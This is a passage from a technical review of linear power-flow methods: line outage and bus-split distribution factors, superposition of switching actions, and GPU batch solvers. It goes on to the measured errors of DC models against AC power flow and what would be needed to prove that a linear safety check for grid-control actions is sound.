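$$f_k+\varphi_{kk}\,c=c,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad c=\frac{f_k}{1-\varphi_{kk}}$$

Every other line $\ell$ picks up $\varphi_{\ell k}c$. Dividing by $f_k$ gives the LODF:

$$\mathrm{LODF}_{\ell k}=\frac{\varphi_{\ell k}}{1-\varphi_{kk}}$$

Suppose the controller proposes to open line 1–2 in the triangle's original state, when that line carries 33.3 MW and line 1–3 is already overloaded at 116.7 MW. Two thirds of any transfer from bus 1 to bus 2 uses the direct line, so $\varphi_{kk}=2/3$ and the cancelling injection is $c=100$ MW. This is three times the line's flow because two thirds of the injection flows over line 1–2 itself. The other third flows through bus 3, which raises the flow on line 1–3 by 33.3 MW to 150 MW and lowers the flow on line 2–3 from 83.3 to 50 MW. With a limit of 110 MW, line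 1–3 would have a loading ratio of 1.36, so the check rejects the action.

To predict the flows after one opening, a program needs one multiplication and one addition per line. It needs the whole new PTDF matrix only if it has more to test in the switched grid, such as a redispatch proposed at the same time or the outages of an N-1 check. The LODFs supply this matrix as well:

$$\mathbf{H}'=\mathbf{H}+\mathrm{LODF}_{:,k}\,\mathbf{H}_{k,:}$$

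The colon stands for a whole column or row. For line 1–3, the LODF is 1. Adding the old row of line 1–2, (1/3, −1/3), to the old row of line 1–3, (2/3, 1/3), gives the correct new row, (1, 0).

### Openings that split the grid

The denominator $1-\varphi_{kk}$ is zero when all of a transfer from $i$ to $j$ flows over line $k$, which happens only if no other path joins the two buses. Such a line is called a bridge, and opening it splits the grid into islands. After line 1–2 has opened, line 1–3 is a bridge. Opening it as well would leave 150 MW of generation with no load, and the DC equations of the full grid would have no solution. Van Dijk and colleagues prove the link between a zero denominator and a split grid using the determinant of the reduced susceptance matrix, which is zero exactly when the grid is disconnected. Opening a line multiplies that determinant by $1-\varphi_{kk}$. They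 also give a corresponding criterion for opening a busbar coupler, the switch that joins two busbars of a substation.

In exact arithmetic, checking whether the denominator is zero would be enough. But computers round, and the numerator is also zero when no other path exists, because no other line carries any share of the transfer. The program may therefore divide one rounding error by another and return an ordinary-looking number, which the check would compare with the limits and might accept. Van Dijk and colleagues warn that their criterion becomes highly sensitive to numerical errors when several lines or couplers open at once.

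A connectivity test should therefore come before any factor is calculated. It uses only the list of which elements attach to which buses, so rounding cannot affect it. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) uses Tarjan's bridge-finding algorithm to remove every line opening and substation split that would create an island in the intact grid or after any outage on its list. The outage condition is much stricter. Opening line 1–2 on the triangle leaves the grid in one piece but turns both remaining lines into bridges, so the filter would exclude it before any flow calculation.

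Applying the stricter condition to every line would rule out too much, because many power stations are already connected to the grid by only one line. The DC solver of Westerbeck and colleagues replaces such a line with an equivalent injection at the substation where it ends. The solver can then treat the loss of the line as the loss of a generator.

### Closing a line

An open line has no flow to redistribute, so the calculation for closing it starts from the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. Marot and colleagues describe an equivalent sequence in which they first inject power to remove the angle difference. They then close the line, which changes nothing because no power flows over it. When they remove the added injection, the flows settle at their new values.

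In the DC model, the flow on the newly closed line is

$$f_r=\frac{\delta_i-\delta_j}{x_r+X_{ij}}$$

where $x_r$ is the line's own reactance and $X_{ij}=\nu^{\top}\tilde{\mathbf{B}}^{-1}\nu$ is the reactance of the existing grid as measured between buses $i$ and $j$. Every other line loses the share of $f_r$ that it would carry of a transfer from $i$ to $j$ in the grid before the closing. Both reactances are positive on an ordinary grid, so the denominator cannot vanish.

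With line 1–2 open on the triangle, the angles at buses 1 and 2 are $150x$ and $50x$ relative to bus 3, a difference of $100x$. The path between them through bus 3 has a reactance of $2x$, so when line 1–2 is closed, it carries $100x/(2x+x)=33.3$ MW from bus 1 to bus 2. Line 1–3 drops from 150 to 116.7 MW and line 2–3 rises from 50 to 83.3 MW, which restores the original state.

The angle difference may also matter for the switchgear. Westerbeck and colleagues mention that a solver could return the angle differences across open couplers, and the flow through a coupler at the moment of a split, so that a program can enforce equipment limits. A check that compares only line flows with thermal limits does not cover these quantities.

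### Splitting and merging buses

A closed coupler behaves like a line with no impedance. Its two busbars have the same voltage angle however much power flows between them, and a transfer from one busbar to the other goes entirely through the coupler. The LODF formula therefore gives zero divided by zero again, although opening the coupler would leave the grid connected. *Bus Split Distribution Factors* (2023), by van Dijk, Viebahn, Cijsouw and van Casteren, introduced factors for this case decades after LODFs had become standard.

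Call the two busbars A and B. The program first finds the coupler flow from the power balance at A, which is the sum of what A's generators, loads and lines bring in. It then needs the effect of stopping one megawatt of that flow. In the version that Westerbeck and colleagues restate, the calculation pushes one extra megawatt out of A over its own lines, divided in proportion to $1/x$, and withdraws the same megawatt at B. The existing PTDFs give the response of the rest of the grid. Part of the megawatt comes back to A through that response, so the formula divides by the part that does not. The result is one number per line, the bus split distribution factor (BSDF), and

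$$f'_\ell=f_\ell+\mathrm{BSDF}_\ell\,f_{\mathrm{coupler}}$$

Suppose the 150 MW at bus 1 of the triangle comes from two generators of 100 and 50 MW. The controller proposes to put the 100 MW generator on bar A with line 1–3, and the 50 MW generator on bar B with line 1–2. Before the split, line 1–3 carries 116.7 MW away from bar A, but the generator there supplies only 100 MW, so 16.7 MW crosses the coupler from B to A. The BSDFs for flow in that direction are −1 for line 1–3 and +1 for the other two lines.

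| Line | Original flow (MW) | Line 1–2 open (MW) | Bus 1 split (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 33.3 | 0 | 50 |
| 1–3 | 116.7 | 150 | 100 |
| 2–3 | 83.3 | 50 | 100 |

The split clears the overload without changing any generator's output, and it would pass even with a 5 per cent margin. But it also turns the triangle into a chain, where losing any one line would split the grid into islands, so a check that forbids islanding after any single outage would reject it.

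Van Dijk and colleagues derive the same kind of factor using matrix algebra. They start with the substation as a single bus and duplicate that bus's rows and columns in the inverse matrix to represent the two bars separately, with the coupler still closed. They then rewrite the Sherman–Morrison update so that the coupler's infinite susceptance drops out. On a six-bus test grid, their example split lowers the largest branch flow by 6 per cent and moves that maximum to a different branch. For a merger, the closing formula applies with $x_r=0$.

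Once a substation is split, moving a generator or load from one bar to the other only shifts an injection between two buses. This leaves the PTDF matrix unchanged, so the ordinary redispatch formula predicts the effect. Moving a line between bars, however, changes the matrix.

### Several changes at once

A controller may propose two switching actions together, and an N-1 check of even one action combines it with an outage. Adding the separate effects of opening two lines does not give the effect of opening both. For example, if three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 70 MW, share a transfer of 90 MW, each carries 30 MW. Opening one line raises the flow on each of the others by 15 MW, to 45 MW. Adding two such increases to the original 30 MW predicts that the last line will carry 60 MW after two lines open, which is within its limit, but it would actually carry all 90 MW.

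One remedy is to apply the LODF or BSDF updates in sequence and recompute the matrix after each. Another is to solve for all the cancelling injections together, which gives multiple-outage distribution factors. Marot and colleagues at RTE use a third method, which extends the superposition rule for injections to topology changes and requires no PTDF matrix.

Let $f^0$ be the flows in the present grid and $f^{(i)}$ the flows after change $i$ alone. The extended theorem holds that the DC flows after all the changes together are a weighted sum of these states,

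$$f^{\mathrm{all}}=\alpha f^0+\sum_i\beta_i f^{(i)},\qquad \alpha=1-\sum_i\beta_i$$

with the same weights for every line in the grid. The weights follow from the fact that each opened line must end up with zero flow. Line $j$ already has zero flow in state $f^{(j)}$, so that state drops out of its equation. Substituting for $\alpha$ and dividing by the line's original flow $f^0_j$ leaves

$$\beta_j+\sum_{i\neq j}\left(1-\frac{f^{(i)}_j}{f^0_j}\right)\beta_i=1$$

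Each change adds one equation, so two openings require a two-by-two system, whatever the size of the grid. The equation for a bus split uses the flow through the coupler instead of the line flow, and the equation for a closing or a merger uses the angle difference across the open element. A single system can mix all four kinds of change.

When two of the three parallel lines open, each ratio is 45/30, so the equations are $\beta_1-0.5\beta_2=1$ and $\beta_2-0.5\beta_1=1$. Both weights are 2 and $\alpha$ is −3. The remaining line then carries $-3\times30+2\times45+2\times45=90$ MW, and the same weighted sum gives zero for each opened line. If all three lines open, the three equations have no solution. The theorem assumes a connected grid, so here too the connectivity test has to come first.

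The weights also show how much the changes interact. Each weight is the cancelling injection a change needs when combined with the others, divided by the injection it needs alone. If neither of two openings changes the flow on the other line, the ratios in the equations are 1, so both weights are 1 and the separate effects add. In one of Marot and colleagues' examples on the 14-bus grid, two distant lines have weights of 1.02 and 1.00, while two neighbouring lines have weights of 1.52 and 1.63. The paper's table swaps the labels of these two pairs, as its caption, its text and the equations make clear.

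The equations divide by the original flow on each line. If that flow is zero and another change would put power on the line, the equations give no usable weights. A flow near zero magnifies any error in the single-change states. A check that uses this method needs another way to handle lightly loaded lines.

### How the extended theorem performs

Marot and colleagues first compared the weighted sums with ordinary DC solutions on the 14-bus grid. They tested pairs of openings, closings, splits and mergers, and one combination of all four kinds. The flows agreed to at least four decimals in every case. Since the theorem is an algebraic identity within the DC model, this agreement confirms the implementation but does not show how close either result is to the AC flows.

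With two actions combined, the weighted sum was faster than the DC solver of LightSim2Grid, a compiled program written for Grid2Op. The median speed-up over 100 trials per grid was 3.1 on 118 buses, 24.4 on 1,354 and 51 on 2,869. The advantage shrinks as the number of actions grows, because the system of equations grows with it. On the 2,869-bus grid, the weighted sum remained faster up to a median of 29 combined actions. According to Marot and colleagues, operators today allow no more than ten manoeuvres in one remedial action.

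The method requires the grid state after each single change as an input. This suits a search over combinations, because the states for 100 single actions are enough to compute the states for all 4,950 pairs. It does not help a runtime shield that tests one switching action without checking N-1 security, because the shield would need as input the same state it is trying to compute.

N-1 security is the more useful case for a shield. Marot and colleagues applied two random switching actions to each test grid and then computed the flows after every line outage. Each case combined three changes, the two actions and the outage, and so required solving a three-by-three system. Their Python program was faster than LightSim2Grid's compiled standard analysis on grids with more than 100 buses, and at least ten times as fast above 1,000 buses. It was still at least five times as fast as LightSim2Grid's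 specialised DC outage analysis, which uses distribution factors. Control rooms already compute the outage states of the present grid, so a shield would only need to add the single-change states for the proposed actions.

The theorem also approximates AC flows when the states in the sum are AC solutions. Marot and colleagues tested this on combinations of three line openings. For each grid, they used 100 combinations whose openings barely interact and 100 in which every weight differs from 1 by at least 0.1. In the first group, the largest error in any line's flow was about 0.1 MW. In the second, errors were almost always below 1 MW and reached 10 MW at a few points, while the DC approximation often had errors above 10 MW, with extremes near 100 MW.

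Much of this accuracy comes from the AC solutions computed beforehand, one for the present grid and one for each single opening. These already include the effects that a DC model omits, so the linear formula only has to predict how the openings interact. The DC solution in the comparison used none of these AC solutions. Adding DC changes to measured flows, as the redispatch check does, would have been a stronger baseline, but Marot and colleagues do not report it. They also do not compare bus splits with AC results, although many learned controllers propose splits.

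### Batch solvers on graphics processors

A controller that searches before proposing an action may have to evaluate thousands of arrangements, each against a full list of outages. These calculations are independent and consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so they run well on graphics processors. Westerbeck and colleagues developed a DC solver that processes arrangements in batches. For each arrangement, it updates the PTDF matrix, using BSDFs for splits and multiple outage factors for disconnections, and then applies LODFs for the N-1 outages. They compared its results with pandapower's DC results for the original arrangement and ten switched ones on each of four grids, and the results agreed to within one part in a million.

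With eight graphics processors, the solver reached 3.8 billion load flows a second on a 2,000-bus grid. These figures count single load flows, and checking one candidate action takes one load flow for each outage to test. On Elia's production grid, with 1,595 outages on the list, one processor ran 48 million load flows a second, enough to check roughly 30,000 candidates a second. The benchmark tried 100 assignments of generators and loads to busbars for each arrangement of the lines, so the solver checked only about 300 different line arrangements a second.

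The 2026 program by Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut uses this solver to search for switching plans. It mutates plans at random, scores tens of thousands per second with the DC model, and checks a varied selection of the best with a full AC power flow, including N-1 outages, before an operator sees any. The whole run takes less than 15 minutes.

*Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) gives up some speed to include voltage and reactive power. It linearises the full AC equations around the state before the switching action. For an ordinary line, the outage factor becomes a two-by-two matrix, because a change in either the angle or the voltage across the line affects both quantities elsewhere. Splits, mergers and closings are again low-rank updates.

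In their example, opening a coupler on a small test grid lowers the voltage at one busbar from 225 to 198 kilovolts according to the AC power flow. The new factors predict 201 kilovolts. Either figure would fail a check that allows voltage to fall by at most 5 per cent, whereas a DC check cannot detect the drop. They report that errors are largest when voltages leave their permitted range, and that the method then usually predicts that a violation will occur but gets its size wrong. In all their accuracy tests, they switched off the automatic controls and generator limits that would influence voltages in a real grid.

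One graphics processor computed 38.7 million of these approximate power flows a second on a 118-bus grid and 1.5 million on a 2,869-bus grid. Titz and colleagues put this at about ten thousand times the rate at which LightSim2Grid, on one processor core, runs a single Newton-Raphson iteration, which gives similar accuracy. Donnot, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking CPU, GPU, and ML Power-Flow Solvers from 14 to 70,000 Buses*, found that LightSim2Grid ran 16 times as fast on average when it used a whole processor. If the same ratio held here, the graphics processor would be several hundred times as fast as LightSim2Grid. The method needs up to seven seconds of preparation, so Titz and colleagues consider it unsuitable for fewer than a few hundred cases.

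Graphics processors now also solve the full AC equations in batches. Donnot and colleagues introduce a solver that runs five Newton-Raphson iterations on every case. Across 9,000 scenarios on each of 15 grids, its worst average mismatch was far below the tolerance they set for conventional solvers. Both this solver and LightSim2Grid on a full processor were faster than the three neural networks tested for the same task. On a 118-bus grid with up to two elements out of service, the best published network had a power-balance error more than a thousand times that of a conventional solver. On this evidence, a designer who wants more accuracy than a DC check offers has little reason to choose a neural network for the power flow.

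These results are less informative about switching. Donnot and colleagues measured speed while varying generation and demand on a fixed topology, as in redispatch. *SABLE* (Park, Song and Kim, 2026) describes another batched AC solver in which all the scenarios in a batch share one topology. Each candidate switching action produces a different topology, and the low-rank updates of the linear methods were designed for that case.

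## Measured errors of linear models against AC power flow

The formulas for redispatch and switching give exactly the same results as a full DC solution, so when a check built on them passes an unsafe action, the cause is the DC model or its data. The DC model's error against AC power flow varies widely between grids and between states of the same grid, and several of its causes grow with loading.

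### Wide angles and high resistance

The DC model replaces the sine of the angle difference with the angle difference itself, which overstates the flow by 4.7 per cent at 30 degrees but by only 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees. The error in a real check is usually smaller because the check starts from injections, not angles. If only one path joins a generator to a load, that path carries all the power the generator sends, and the DC model gets the flow right at any angle. Errors appear when power divides between parallel paths whose lines have different angle differences.

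Suppose bus 1 of the triangle sends power to bus 3, nothing enters or leaves at bus 2, and the angle difference between buses 1 and 3 is 30 degrees. The angle difference is 30 degrees across the direct line and 15 degrees across each line on the path through bus 2. With no losses and nominal voltages, the direct line carries 65.9 per cent of the power, compared with the two thirds that the DC model predicts. The DC model therefore overstates the flow on the direct line by 1.2 per cent and understates the flow through bus 2 by 2.3 per cent. Only an understated flow can cause a false acceptance, so here one can occur only on the two lines through bus 2, which have the smaller angle differences.

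*Resilient Transmission Grid Design* (2017) compares upgrade plans made with a DC model against plans made with a relaxation of the AC equations. The DC plans performed reasonably well only on grids with small angle differences and limited damage. They performed poorly on heavily damaged grids, even with tighter angle limits. A controller that acts after several lines have tripped operates under similar conditions.

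Resistance also changes how power divides between lines. A line's susceptance is $x/(r^2+x^2)$, but the DC model uses $1/x$, which is 6 per cent too high when the resistance is a quarter of the reactance. If all lines have the same ratio of resistance to reactance and all voltages are equal, the error is the same proportion on every line, and each line's share of the power stays correct. If two parallel lines have the same reactance, but one has negligible resistance and the other has $r=x/4$, the DC model splits the power equally, while the AC equations put 51.5 per cent on the line with negligible resistance, for small angles and equal voltages. That share rises to 67 per cent if the other line's resistance equals its reactance, as it can on distribution lines.

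*Lossy DC Power Flow* (Simpson-Porco, 2016) reviews earlier accuracy studies and reports significant errors once resistance reaches a quarter of reactance. It adds that errors tend to be worse in large networks.

### Losses and the generator that supplies them

Generation equals demand in a DC model, so a generation schedule computed with one leaves nothing to cover losses. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) concludes that schedules from DC optimal power flow (OPF), which finds the cheapest generator outputs within the grid's limits, never satisfy the AC equations without adjustment. In operation, other generators make up the shortfall, so a check needs to consider which lines carry the extra power.

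A DC model's measured error can be large or small depending on how the AC calculation used for comparison assigns losses to generators. Suppose a grid with 10,000 MW of demand loses 2 per cent. If the AC calculation assigns all the losses to one slack generator, the lines around that generator carry 200 MW that the DC model leaves out, whereas if a hundred generators share the losses equally, each adds 2 MW. Titz and colleagues found large DC errors on their 2,869-bus grid but acknowledge that spreading the slack over several generators would have reduced them.

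A redispatch check that starts from measured flows misses only the change in losses that the action causes. Studies that compare a full DC solution with a full AC solution measure a larger error than this check would make.

### Reactive flow and low voltage

On the triangle, line 1–3 passed the check at 106.7 MW, but 40 Mvar of reactive flow brings its loading to 113.9 MVA, above its rating of 110 MVA. Low voltage makes the overload worse. At 0.95 of nominal voltage, 113.9 MVA requires as much current as about 120 MVA at nominal voltage, so the true loading ratio is 1.09, compared with the 0.97 calculated in the check.

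Reactive flow or low voltage alone could make this a false acceptance. A reactive flow of 27 Mvar would use up the line's remaining capacity at nominal voltage, and a voltage of 0.97 per unit would do the same with no reactive flow. Small reactive flows add little to the loading because total loading in MVA is the square root of the sum of the squares of active and reactive power. On this line, 20 Mvar adds 1.9 MVA, 40 Mvar adds 7.3 MVA and 60 Mvar adds 15.7 MVA.

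A 5 per cent margin would not cover the two effects together. A redispatch that left line 1–3 at exactly 104.5 MW would pass the check, but with the same reactive flow and voltage, the line would be 7 per cent over its rating.

*The Risk of Cascading Failures in Electrical Grids Triggered by Extreme Weather Events* (2021) plots the loading of each branch in a DC model against its loading in an AC model. Some branches are more heavily loaded in the AC model because reactive power adds to their loading. The DC model underestimates the loading of these branches, so a check that relies on it can accept actions that overload them.

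An engineer can correct for part of this while still using the linear model. The control room measures reactive flow and voltage, so the check can combine the measured reactive flow with the predicted active flow and use the measured voltage to convert the result to current. This still misses the changes in reactive flow and voltage that the action causes, which are often small for a modest redispatch but can be large for a switching action. Opening a line, for example, removes the reactive power that its capacitance supplied and pushes more power onto the remaining lines.

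### Voltage collapse, reactive limits and tap changers

A check can predict every active flow correctly and still accept an action that leaves the grid close to voltage collapse. Suppose a source holds nominal voltage at one end of a lossless line with reactance $x$, and a load at the other end draws active power $P$ and no reactive power. The AC equations give the load's voltage $V$ and its power in terms of the angle difference $\delta$:

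$$V=\cos\delta,\qquad P=\frac{\sin 2\delta}{2x}$$

The power cannot exceed $1/(2x)$, which it reaches at 45 degrees, where the voltage is 0.71. For any larger load, the AC equations have no solution. The DC equation, $P=\delta/x$, has no maximum. The voltage falls to 0.95 at 60 per cent of the maximum power and to 0.85 at 90 per cent. Up to the maximum, the line carries exactly what the load draws, as the DC model predicts. If the line's thermal limit is higher than $1/(2x)$, which is most likely on a long line, a check of thermal limits alone will accept a load that the line cannot supply.

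A generator beside the load can supply reactive power. If it holds the voltage at nominal, the line can deliver up to $1/x$, twice as much as before. But once the generator reaches its reactive limit, the voltage falls as the load grows, and the most the line can deliver drops towards $1/(2x)$. An AC sensitivity calculated before the limit is reached also misses this, because it treats the generator's voltage as fixed. Titz and colleagues' accuracy figures exclude the effect.

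Tap changers adjust a transformer's turns ratio in steps, over tens of seconds or minutes, to hold the voltage on the load side. If a switching action lowers that voltage by 5 per cent, a load that behaves like a fixed resistance at first draws about 10 per cent less power. As the taps restore the voltage, the demand returns and the upstream flow rises. A check run before the voltage recovers uses measurements of the temporarily reduced load, so it underestimates the later flows. An AC power flow started from the same measurements would also underestimate them unless it modelled how the load recovers.

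### What the accuracy studies measured

Purchala, Meeus and colleagues (2005), in *Usefulness of DC power flow for active power flow analysis*, tried to measure how far each DC assumption can fail before the results become unacceptable. They randomly varied the line parameters of a test network and compared DC with AC flows. Chipli (2021), in *Automating AC Power Flow Simulations*, summarises a test on the Belgian high-voltage grid, which has about 700 buses, 900 lines and a winter peak of 13 GW. Angle differences stayed below 7 degrees on all lines and below 2 degrees on 94 per cent of them. Chipli's conditions for using a DC model are that reactance is more than four times resistance and that voltages have a standard deviation below 0.01 per unit. He names the flat-voltage assumption as the biggest source of error.

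The sine approximation is off by only 0.25 per cent at 7 degrees, which explains why angles were not the main problem. Small voltage differences matter so much because line resistance lets them drive active power. For example, if a line has $r=x/4$, an angle difference of 2 degrees and nominal voltage at both ends, lowering the receiving-end voltage to 0.98 of nominal without changing the angle raises the active power entering the line by 12 per cent. The same drop would have a smaller relative effect on a line with a larger angle difference.

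In a newer comparison, Titz and colleagues studied every non-islanding single-branch outage on three test grids. They calculated the angles and active injections at every bus with the DC model, their voltage-sensitive linear model and a full AC power flow. The voltage-sensitive model was far closer to AC than the DC model was on both quantities. Its largest errors were in reactive injections. On the 14-bus grid, it was accurate for almost all outages, with moderate errors for one.

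These curves pool every bus and every outage and do not give the error in line flow. Shifting all angles equally changes no flow, but a one-degree error in the angle difference across a line changes its DC flow by 20 per cent if the true difference is five degrees. The curves are good evidence that including voltage improves a linear model, but they do not give an operator a safety margin for a particular line.

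An average line-flow error would not be enough either. Suppose a grid has 200 lines, of which 195 are lightly loaded and have errors of 1 per cent of their limits. The other five are close to their limits, and the model understates their flows by 8 per cent of the limit. The average error is only 1.2 per cent, but a 5 per cent margin could fail on all five heavily loaded lines. When studies express errors as a percentage of flow, harmless errors can also look large. For example, predicting 2 MW on a line that carries 1 MW is a harmless error of 100 per cent.

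A more useful study would report the signed error as a share of the line's limit, with separate results for lines predicted to be near their limits. It would also count false acceptances at each margin and separate redispatches from switching actions, since DC errors approached 100 MW in the most extreme cases of Marot and colleagues' line-opening tests.

*Numerical Comparisons of Linear Power Flow Approximations* also criticizes most studies for concentrating on approximation error and neglecting whether the solutions are feasible under the AC equations. Research on optimal transmission switching has tested feasibility more directly.

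### Switching plans optimised on a DC model

Optimal transmission switching chooses which lines to open and how much each generator produces, to minimise the cost of generation. Opening one line can relieve congestion on another, allowing cheap generators to run. In *Primal and dual bounds for Optimal Transmission Switching*, Coffrin, Hijazi and colleagues (2014) note that claims of savings up to 10 per cent came mainly from DC studies of two test networks. They compared models across a wider set of networks and judged the DC model "inadequate" for the problem. Switching could still reduce costs, with savings ranging from 0 to 29 per cent depending on the benchmark.

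In *AC-Informed DC Optimal Transmission Switching via Admittance Sensitivity-Augmented Constraints and Repair Costs*, Gupta (2026) used a DC model to optimise switching plans on ten public test grids. Gupta then held each plan's connections fixed and ran an AC optimal power flow, which looks for generator outputs and voltages that satisfy every limit. Seven of the ten plans failed, and the other three were no cheaper than leaving all lines closed.

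| Buses | Lines the DC plan opened | AC cost with no switching ($) | AC result for the DC plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 2,178 | Infeasible |
| 30 | 13 | 8,209 | Infeasible |
| 39 | 7 | 138,416 | Feasible, $138,454 |
| 118 | 37 | 97,214 | Infeasible |
| 179 | 86 | 754,266 | Feasible, $755,304 |
| 200 | 11 | 27,558 | Feasible, $27,558 |
| 300 | 97 | 565,220 | Infeasible |
| 500 | 151 | 454,759 | Infeasible |
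| 1,888 | 88 | 1,402,531 | Infeasible |
| 2,383 | 487 | 1,868,192 | Infeasible |

Gupta gives general causes but does not diagnose the individual failures. Opening lines redistributes reactive flow and removes the reactive power those lines produced, which can push voltages or generators past their limits. Losses can also rise until the available generation no longer covers them. Some of the seven failures may also come from the solver rather than the plan, as can happen with an AC power flow.

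The test was lenient in one respect, because the AC calculation could choose new generator outputs to make each plan feasible, whereas a runtime shield has to check an action with the outputs the controller proposes. Any plan that failed this test would also fail with its outputs fixed.

But these plans are much more drastic than anything a learned controller does in one step. The plan for the 14-bus grid opens seven of its 20 lines and saves nothing, even in the DC model. On the 118-bus grid, opening 37 lines saves only about 0.1 per cent of the generation cost in the DC model. The DC model does not account for the voltage support these lines provide, so the optimiser could open them without penalty. The 70 per cent failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a linear check would wrongly pass a single switching action. Small plans can fail too, though. On the 30-bus grid, a modified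 version of the DC model produced a plan that opened only two lines, and the AC calculation found no feasible solution for that plan either.

*Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) notes that large grids probably have many plans with the same optimal DC cost. The plan chosen by the DC optimisation had no feasible AC solution in any scenario tested. The study generated alternative plans and classified them as infeasible, safe, or having small unavoidable overloads. Two standard methods of generating alternatives each found several safe plans on a 73-bus grid, but almost none on a 617-bus grid. Safe plans can therefore exist among those the DC model rates as good, but an AC calculation is needed to identify them.

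### Correcting the DC model

Gupta's modified model adds penalties and limits for changes in voltage and angle, estimated from the AC state before switching. Its plans were feasible on nine of the ten grids and saved money on five, by at most 1.9 per cent. Part of the improvement came from switching less, since the model opened no lines on three grids. The results also depended on the weight of the penalties, and a heavier penalty was not reliably safer. On the 118-bus grid, weights up to 1 gave feasible plans but weights of 5 and 10 did not. On the 1,888-bus grid, only weights of 100 and above worked.

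On three grids, Gupta reports a lower DC cost for the modified model than for the plain DC optimisation, although the modified model minimises the same cost with extra penalties and limits. That cannot happen if both programs solve the same model to optimality, so the reported DC costs need to be read with care. The AC feasibility results do not depend on them.

*AC-Informed DC Optimal Transmission Switching Problems via Parameter Optimization* (2024) instead tunes the DC model's parameters so that DC flows match the apparent power, active and reactive combined, in AC solutions. The resulting switching decisions performed better when tested in AC, reducing costs by up to 44 per cent in some cases. Gupta objects that such tuning depends on how well the training cases represent the grid. This is a serious limitation for a runtime shield, because switching moves the grid away from the configurations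 used for training.

Nobody knows how far most large DC plans are from the best AC plan. According to *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026), the largest benchmark reported for the full AC problem has 500 buses. *A Cycle-Based Formulation and Valid Inequalities for DC Power Transmission Problems with Switching* (2014) accepts the criticism of the DC model but argues that the model may be good enough for many planning problems. Planners have months to follow a DC study with an AC one, but a controller's final check allows no such time.

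There is less evidence on substation splits. *Optimal Transmission Switching and Busbar Splitting in Hybrid AC/DC Grids* (2024), which covers grids that also contain real direct-current lines, cites earlier work reporting that line openings chosen with a DC model do not bring the same benefits in AC, and formulates switching with the full AC equations instead. In the clearest example of a split, a small grid studied by Titz and colleagues, the voltage at one busbar falls by 12 per cent, so the same power requires 14 per cent more current. The busbar's angle moves from −0.2 to −14 degrees, while the voltage-sensitive model predicts −12. The example shows that a single action can produce an error larger than a typical margin, but one small grid is not enough to establish how often splits do this.

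### Instability between two steady states

Even a perfect AC power flow describes only a steady state. A switching action disturbs the generators, whose rotors must settle at new angles relative to one another. In transient instability, one or more generators fall out of step within seconds, and protection disconnects them. In an oscillation, groups of generators swing against each other, and if the damping is too weak, the swings grow until equipment trips. In either case, the calculated steady state may satisfy every limit, but the grid never reaches it or does not stay there.

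*Effect of Toplogy Control on System Reliability TVA Test Case* (2015) requires switching plans to be stable as well as AC feasible, and notes that most studies used small test systems and DC models. The power flow equations do not include time, inertia or generator controls, so a more accurate linear check still cannot detect instability. Detecting it requires a model of how the generators move.

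The table lists the conditions under which a DC-based linear check can pass an unsafe action, with a test that would catch each one.

| Condition | What the linear check misses | Added test |
|---|---|---|
| Wide angle differences on parallel paths | A different division of power, with too little predicted on some lines | AC power flow after the action |
| High or uneven resistance relative to reactance | A different division of power, and active flow driven by voltage differences | AC power flow with line resistances |
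| High losses | Extra flow from the generators that supply the losses | AC power flow that shares losses among the generators that would really respond |
| Large reactive flow | Current above the thermal limit | AC power flow, with limits on current instead of active power |
| Low voltage | A voltage violation, and more current for the same power | Voltage-sensitive factors as a screen, then AC power flow |
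| A generator at its reactive limit | Falling voltage and a lower maximum transfer | AC power flow that enforces reactive limits |
| Tap changers still moving | Load and current that rise again minutes later | AC power flows before and after the taps move, with a model of load recovery |
| Closeness to voltage collapse | The absence of any solution slightly beyond the present load | Continuation power flow, which raises the load in steps until no solution remains |
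| Transient instability | Generators that fall out of step within seconds | Time-domain simulation of the generators and their controls |
| Poorly damped oscillation | Swings that grow after the action | Small-signal analysis, which calculates the damping of each mode of oscillation |

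## What can be proved about a linear check

Measured errors show how a linear model performed on the grids and states tested. To rule out false acceptance, an operator needs a limit on the error that also holds in untested states. Several methods can supply such a limit or avoid the need for one, but each proof covers only a stated region and rests on assumptions that may not hold on a real grid.

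### From an error bound to a margin

Let $f_\ell$ be the true flow on line $\ell$ after an action and $\hat f_\ell$ the predicted flow. Suppose somebody has proved that $|f_\ell-\hat f_\ell|\le e_\ell$ for every state and action in a region $R$. For an action in $R$, the check then accepts only if

$$|\hat f_\ell|+e_\ell\le F_\ell\quad\text{for every line }\ell$$

Since $|f_\ell|$ cannot exceed $|\hat f_\ell|+e_\ell$, no accepted action overloads a line. The margin as a fraction of the limit is $m=e_\ell/F_\ell$, which can differ from line to line.

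On the triangle, the predicted flow on line 1–3 after the 30 MW redispatch was 106.7 MW, against a limit of 110 MW, so the check can guarantee that line's safety only if $e_\ell$ is at most 3.3 MW. The bound also limits false rejections. A prediction exceeds the true flow by at most $e_\ell$, so the check accepts every action that keeps each line's true flow at or below $F_\ell-2e_\ell$. With a bound of 5 MW, line 1–3 always passes the check if its true flow is at most 100 MW, but it may fail if its true flow is between 100 and 110 MW. A looser bound is still valid, but it leaves more of the line's capacity unused.

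The bound has to cover the quantity that the limit restricts. If a line's rating is in MVA, a bound on the error in active power is not enough. The program must also be able to determine, before acting, whether the resulting state will lie in $R$. Its inputs include the proposed injections and connections but not the voltages that will result. If $R$ includes only states with voltages within 5 per cent of nominal, a DC check cannot confirm that condition, so the guarantee holds only if something else keeps the voltages in that range.

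### Why DC schedules never satisfy the AC equations

*Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, by Kyri Baker, shows that no DC OPF schedule can satisfy the AC equations if loads draw fixed amounts of power, line resistances are positive and at least one line carries power. The main proof adds up the DC power balance over all buses. Every line flow appears once as power leaving a bus and once as power arriving at another, so the flows cancel. Total generation therefore equals total load, with no generation left to cover losses. This result may seem to rule out any guarantee based on a DC model.

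Baker also argues that the DC voltages and angles still fail the AC equations after generation is adjusted for losses. For wider angles, the proof makes an invalid step by differentiating both sides of an equation assumed to hold at only one point. The argument from losses does not depend on this step.

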